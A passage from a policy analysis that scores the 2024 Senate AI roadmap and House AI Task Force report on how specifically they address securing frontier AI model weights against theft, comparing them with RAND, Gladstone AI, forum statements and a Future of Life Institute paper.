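5. What event or level of danger sets the duty off?
6. By when?
7. What money or legal power would they use?
8. How would an outsider find out whether they had done it?

This is an informal test made for this comparison. Neither group set out to meet it, and another reader might add questions or score the answers differently. It measures how ready a proposal was for someone to act on, and a precise proposal can still be a bad idea.

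### Scores for eight recommendations

The table covers the four Senate lines most relevant to lab security and the two House passages closest to it. For comparison, it also includes one RAND recommendation, to gather all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, and Gladstone AI's proposal to license frontier developers. "Partly" means the answer is incomplete, such as "the relevant committees" without saying which.

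| Recommendation | Thing protected | Threat | Measure | Who acts | Trigger | Deadline | Money or power | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate: security standards | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Senate: classification | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Senate: export controls | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly |
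| Senate: ISAC | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| House: industry protects defence data and algorithms | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| House: cybersecurity of federal AI systems | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| RAND: gather copies of the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Gladstone AI: license developers | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |

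Neither congressional group attached a deadline to any of its six recommendations. The senators were most specific about measures, because classification, export controls and information-sharing centres are all tools the government already uses. They were much less specific about what they wanted to protect and from whom. The House Task Force, by contrast, clearly stated that data and algorithms important to defence needed protection, but did not say what industry should do to protect them.

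The export control recommendation is marked "yes" for money or power because of the passages around it, where the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group described the Commerce Department's authority over export controls as "broad and exclusive" and asked for more funding for the Bureau of Industry and Security. The standards recommendation similarly gets some credit because the senators suggested using federal procurement and listed auditing standards beside the security ones.

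RAND's researchers answered the practical questions well, but they could not oblige anyone to act and set no date. Gladstone AI's proposal was the most specific overall. It called for an agency with licences and inspections, and for duties based on how much computing power a developer uses in training. It only partly addressed timing, putting interim safeguards first and legislation afterwards. Federal policy has moved further from this proposal than from any of the others, and its detail gives opponents more to object to.

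### The classification line, question by question

The Senate roadmap's suggestion that some AI systems be treated as classified is the boldest idea in either document. But "an AI system" could mean the weights alone, or also the code that runs them, the training data and the company's records of how it built the model. A law protecting "an AI system" might not cover an engineer who leaves with a notebook of training methods.

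The Senate roadmap comes closest to discussing theft when it describes the threat of an adversary acquiring an AI system. But it does not specify who counts as an adversary or how one might acquire the system. The adversary could be a foreign intelligence service that breaks into a server, a criminal gang that bribes an engineer, or a front company that signs a contract for access, and a committee would have to decide which of these to legislate against.

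The senators were clearest about the measure, classification. It has long-established rules, and the comparison with Restricted Data points a drafter to a particular statute. A generous scorer could argue that the comparison also includes the Energy Department's legal powers and inspections, which would change two of the line's "no" answers to "partly". But the senators only suggested "approaches such as" the nuclear one, so a committee could have adopted secrecy without the rest.

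The senators left it to "the relevant committees" to write the framework, and at least four Senate committees could have claimed the job. Armed Services oversees the nuclear weapons programme, Energy and Natural Resources oversees most of the rest of the Energy Department, Intelligence oversees the spy agencies, and Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs deals with government information generally. Each could reasonably have waited for another to start. The senators also did not say which official would classify a model once the framework existed.

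The trigger is "such a grave risk to national security". The word "grave" resembles the existing rule for Top Secret information, whose release officials expect to cause "exceptionally grave damage", but officials apply that rule to documents they can read. If testers found that a model cut the time a trained chemist needs to plan a nerve agent from six weeks to two, one official might call that a grave risk, while another might say the chemist would have managed anyway. The framework would have had to settle such cases, so the senators could fairly say that they had left the matter open on purpose.

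The Senate roadmap offered its recommendations for consideration "in the 118th Congress and beyond", which put no committee under pressure to act. Its funding priorities included testing tools for the National Nuclear Security Administration, but it did not connect these tools with classifying AI models. It asked the executive branch to keep Congress informed about its AI work, but it did not commit anyone to telling the public if a committee considered classifying models and decided against it.

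To answer all eight questions, the senators would have had to recommend, for example, that the Armed Services Committee draft a bill by the end of September 2024 under which the Secretary of Energy would classify the weights of any model that, in government tests, helps a non-expert make a biological weapon. The bill would set aside $50 million a year for the tests and require the Energy Department's inspector general to report every year on whether companies guard the classified weights. Each added detail would have given the four senators, who came from both parties, another point to disagree on.

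### Where the senators were exact

The senators agreed on details on other subjects, such as funding. They asked the Senate Appropriations Committee to work towards at least $32 billion a year for AI outside defence, a figure from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. According to their summary of the second forum, all the participants had supported spending at least $8 billion in fiscal year 2024, $16 billion in 2025 and $32 billion from 2026.

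The senators also endorsed several bills by number, including one to give researchers shared computing and another to measure how automation affects jobs. They wanted Congress to make clear that small businesses could use the federal 7(a) loan programme to pay for software and cloud computing, and cited the bill that would do it. This recommendation was more precise than what they offered firms whose main product the government might declare secret.

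None of the four lines on lab security cites a bill, though the senators had less to cite. The bills on loans and research already had sponsors, but the nearest equivalent on security, a framework that Mitt Romney and three other senators proposed in April 2024, was not yet a bill.

Naming an existing bill seems to have helped. On 31 July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved two bills the roadmap had mentioned, the CREATE AI Act on shared computing and the Future of AI Innovation Act. Neither became law in that Congress, but both got further than the classification idea. Specific wording may not be the main reason, since senators agree more easily to fund research than to impose secrecy.

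### The words they used

The Senate roadmap does not contain the words "weights", "theft", "steal", "espionage" or "trade secret". It refers once to the "number of model parameters", as one possible basis for deciding which models to regulate. Parameters, the numbers that make up a model, are roughly the same thing as weights, but the phrase concerns a model's size rather than what a spy might copy.

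The senators wrote "cybersecurity" as one word only in passages about elections, where they supported grants for local election offices and praised CISA's work. They wrote "cyber security" when discussing the standards described above, and elsewhere used "cyber" mainly for American operations and for Russian and Chinese policy.

The Senate roadmap comes closest to discussing company secrets in its advice on regulating AI by its capabilities, where it says any such system should be one that "protects proprietary information". This probably refers to secrets that companies would have to show to regulators. An agency that collects design details from several rival developers needs to guard them, since a spy who broke into it could learn about all the companies at once. But the phrase is not a recommendation that the companies themselves protect anything.

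Word searches are a crude guide to what the two documents covered. The Senate roadmap described an adversary acquiring a system without using the word "theft", while the House Task Force report discussed attempts to steal from AI companies but recommended nothing about them. Still, a committee aide checking what the senators had proposed against the theft of AI models would have found nothing under that name, and would have had to recognise the subject in passages about something else.

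### What experts had told the senators

The roadmap does not use the word "weights", although the senators had already been urged to protect model weights. In November 2023, the Institute for Law & AI, then called the Legal Priorities Project, submitted a statement to the sixth forum, on privacy and liability, that urged Congress to "create strong incentives to secure and protect model weights". Its other proposals against criminal misuse included mandatory testing of models for dangerous abilities and strict liability for developers. Developers would have to pay for harm from attacks on critical infrastructure, or from attacks involving biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, even if they had been careful.

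Liability can give developers a reason to invest in security. If a developer had to pay for an attack that someone carried out with a stolen copy of its model, it would have a reason to use guards and monitoring to avoid a ruinous bill. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so damage beyond that amount would not increase its incentive, and victims would have to show which model the attackers had used. Still, with a liability law, Congress would not have to decide how many guards a company needs.

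Two participants in the eighth forum, on 6 December 2023, also raised security in writing. In *Written statement*, Bourgon (2023) wrote on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. He argued that developers should not build such systems until scientists broadly agreed that doing so was safe and people could secure the systems so that they did not "fall into the hands of malicious or incautious actors".

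A footnote in Bourgon's statement is more important for judging the roadmap. In it, he wrote that AI company executives had acknowledged they could not secure their systems against highly motivated state actors, and that independent analysis supported this. The footnote linked to a 2023 RAND working paper, the interim version of RAND's study of weight security. Bourgon's statement is dated 29 November, more than five months before the senators published the roadmap.

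Some senators may have discounted Bourgon's statement because he also wrote that human extinction was the most likely outcome if developers built smarter-than-human AI before learning to control it. Several others at the forum were far less worried. But the footnote relied on executives' statements and RAND's analysis, so a reader could accept it without accepting his forecast.

Bourgon said more about chips than about guarding models, and gave no detail on how a company should protect its weights. He proposed a registry of advanced chips that would record each chip's location, owner, use and cluster size, and a larger budget for the Commerce Department to enforce export controls. The roadmap did support more money for the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, though others had been asking for that too.

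Kaplan's (2023) *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* described the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic, which he co-founded, had published that September. The policy sorted models into levels loosely based on the government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Models that posed a greater risk of catastrophe needed stricter "safety, security, and operational standards". If the company's models improved faster than its safeguards, it would have to pause training of more powerful ones. Kaplan hoped such policies would serve as a prototype for regulation.

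On the eight questions, Kaplan offered the senators a trigger that tied a company's duties to what its models could do, which their own recommendations lacked. But he did not mention theft or model weights, so his statement alone would have given them little reason to think of spies. Anthropic had been much more specific in July, when it published its proposal for two-party control.

*Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Chuck Schumer's office, lists fifteen participants who submitted statements, including Aleksander Madry, then OpenAI's head of preparedness, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) called AI "the ultimate dual-use technology" and said that competition in the open-source community could help improve safety and security controls. According to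 the roadmap's summary of the forum, participants disagreed widely about catastrophic risk but agreed that more research was needed. The summary does not include Bourgon's point about securing systems.

The ninth forum, on national security, took place the same day. One guest was Anna Puglisi, a former US counterintelligence official for East Asia and co-author of a book on Chinese industrial espionage, who was well placed to tell the senators how AI research might leak to China. Most of the other guests came from defence companies, think tanks and the military, and the senators' office described the subject as using AI to strengthen American defence, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*.

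Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks*, began his list of agreed points from that forum with the advantages of American leadership in AI and the need to invest in the defence AI industry. The roadmap's summary says that participants raised awareness of China's heavy investment in AI and aggressive pursuit of it, but does not mention espionage. Puglisi may have discussed espionage at the closed forum, but if so, the senators left it out of their account.

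These statements show that the senators had heard of the problem, but not that anyone at the forums had given them a solution. The Institute for Law & AI had said what to protect, Bourgon had described the threat, and Kaplan had explained how to make duties depend on a model's capabilities. The senators' staff would still have had to combine these points and find the detailed measures elsewhere.

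### How one group filled in the details

On 17 June 2024, 33 days after the roadmap, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for strict regulation of advanced AI, published a policy paper that showed how much more specific the senators could have been. *Turning Vision into Action* (2024) went through the roadmap's subjects in turn and proposed legislation for most of them. It praised the senators' grasp of the issues but complained that in most cases they had encouraged committees to consider frameworks instead of proposing them.

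| Subject | The senators in May 2024 | The institute in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Information-sharing centre | Explore whether there is a need for one | Set it up and require developers to send it documents |
| Export controls on AI systems | Work out when, or if, to apply them | Pass the ENFORCE Act and treat the publication of some weights as an export |
| Security mechanisms in chips | Investigate whether they are feasible | Require them for training advanced models |
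| Testing before release | Work out when it should be compulsory | Give independent auditors the power to block a release |
| Open models | Study the choices | Test the models in secure settings and allow officials to stop publication |
| Classification | Work out when a model should be secret | No proposal |
| Protecting weights from theft | No proposal | No proposal |

The institute was most specific about which models its rules should cover. It suggested several thresholds, any one of which would be enough. A model might qualify if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, had more than 100 billion parameters, was trained on more than two trillion tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word), or scored above a set level on a test of dangerous abilities.

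With a more efficient training method, a developer might need only 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the first threshold, to train a model with 60 billion parameters. The rules would still apply if the developer used three trillion tokens of text. A developer could avoid one threshold by redesigning its model, but avoiding all of them would be harder. The rules might also cover harmless models. The institute estimated that its computing threshold, a tenth of the one in President Biden's executive order, would cover fewer than ten models at the time.

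It would have the information-sharing centre designate any model above these thresholds as a matter of national security concern, and developers would have to send the centre documents explaining their decisions before, during and after training. This specifies the measure, actor and trigger much better than the senators did. But it would also make the centre something close to a regulator. Health-ISAC and similar bodies work because members choose to join and trust one another, and companies might be less willing to report a break-in to an office that also judged their models.

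The institute's centre would mostly have collected information about how models behave. The institute cited as one precedent the duty under Biden's order to report the physical and cybersecurity protections for training. It could have built on that duty to ask companies how they guard their weights, but its recommendation did not cover this.

On chips, the institute disagreed with the senators' suggestion that feasibility was an open question. It wrote that all hardware relevant to AI development already had some form of "trusted platform module", a component that stores secret keys and reports on whether a machine is in its proper state. Some newer chips, notably the H100, could also close off parts of their memory from other software. The institute wanted to use these features to show where a chip was and switch it off if someone broke the export rules. It argued that the government could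 then relax its controls on chips for harmless uses in countries such as China.

Closing off memory can also protect a model's weights while a chip is using them. RAND recommended confidential computing for this purpose. The institute also recommended chips that allow confidential computing, but to protect users' privacy rather than to prevent theft.

For open models, the institute proposed that auditors who needed a model's weights to test it work in a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, a room the government approves for handling secret intelligence. This is the closest the paper comes to a rule for guarding weights, but it would mostly protect weights that developers planned to publish if the model passed. The institute proposed nothing comparable for the much longer time that a closed model's weights spend on its developer's own servers.

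The paper shows that a small policy team could turn most of the senators' lines into detailed proposals in about a month, which weakens the excuse that the roadmap could not have been more specific. But adding detail did not by itself bring lab security into the discussion. An organisation deeply worried about dangerous AI wrote 26 pages without proposing how to stop someone from stealing it, which makes the roadmap's lack of detail on lab security easier to excuse.

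### Praise and complaints

Reactions to the Senate roadmap were mostly negative, according to *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024). Some people in industry praised it, including IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, who had attended the first forum. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that the roadmap had "minimal calls for explicit guardrails" and mainly asked committees to examine how existing rules applied to AI.

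The IAPP commented on the amount of regulation and the Future of Life Institute on the lack of urgency, but neither objected that the senators had said too little about theft. This may be because groups that comment on AI policy tend to care about consumers, workers, privacy or model safety. The people who worry most about spies work in company security teams and intelligence agencies, and they seldom issue statements about Senate reports. The New York Times story about the hacker who breached OpenAI, which made the subject easier to understand, came out seven weeks after the roadmap.

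Iyer and Hendrix (2024), in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*, collected fifteen responses from experts and organisations, including the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. Once the House report was out, the bigger doubt was whether it would lead to anything. NOTUS, in *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations*, judged quick action unlikely, with only a few legislative days left in the year. Jay Obernolte, the co-chair, said that he and his colleagues had been "very vocal in the belief that something needs to be done", but also that the future of the Task Force was unclear.

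### The defences and the dates

Schumer defended the roadmap when he presented it on the Senate floor, saying that Congress "can't and won't solve every challenge AI presents today" but now had a foundation, according to CIO Dive. On this view, the senators were right to be general because their job was to direct the committees, which would write the laws. Mike Rounds had made a similar point after the December forums, when he told reporters that the committees should now decide which parts of the subject to take up.

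The Senate normally leaves such details to committees, whose staff know more about export law or nuclear secrecy than four senators with a broad brief. But this depends on the committees having enough time. The forums ended in December 2023 and the roadmap came out five months later, less than six months before the November election. The Future of Life Institute warned in June that the election could disrupt legislative priorities and personnel, and it did. By 13 November, Roll Call's *Schumer’s AI road map might take GOP detour* (2024) expected President-elect Trump's views to guide Congress on AI. He had called the technology a "superpower" in a June interview and framed it as a contest with China.

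The change of majority did not have to be bad for lab security, since a Congress that saw AI as a contest with China might have been expected to care more about theft. But new committee chairs would have found little in the roadmap to save them time. The defence is therefore weaker for the lines on lab security than for the spending proposals, which a new majority could adopt or reject as they stood.

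The senators also said that the roadmap was "not an exhaustive menu of policy proposals". That justifies leaving out distillation and staff vetting, but it does not explain why the recommendations they did include were so vague.

A better defence is that the senators published only what they believed had bipartisan support, which they called "areas of consensus". A vague line that four senators can sign may be worth more than a precise one that only two support, and agreeing to study classification was a large step for Congress. But basic security seems unlikely to have been too controversial to mention. Bourgon wanted to stop development of the most powerful systems, and Anthropic was building frontier models, yet both had called for security to keep up with the risk. A company might have resisted compulsory rules, but the senators could have explicitly encouraged voluntary ones, as they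 did when they asked companies to test their models before release.

The senators also have some excuse because they could not have cited RAND's final report, which set out detailed security levels but was published 15 days after the roadmap. They could have cited the 2023 interim paper, which Bourgon had referred them to in a footnote. They also had Anthropic's July 2023 proposals, the request from the Institute for Law & AI, and Gladstone AI's March 2024 plan. These sources were enough to support a line recommending that developers protect model weights against theft, though not a complete standard.

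The House Task Force does not have the same excuse, because RAND's final report had been public for more than six months when the Task Force published its own. Its main defence is that it chose to proceed in small steps and leave each field to the agency that already oversaw it. Members could reasonably prefer this to a new AI agency, given how fast the technology was changing and how little Congress agreed on. This approach explains why the Task Force proposed nothing like Gladstone AI's licences, but not why it made no small recommendation about theft. Asking the Pentagon's AI suppliers how they guard their models, for example, would have stayed within a single field.

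An incremental approach also depends on follow-up, and Obernolte could not say whether the Task Force would continue. Congress did act on security a year later, with Section 1513.
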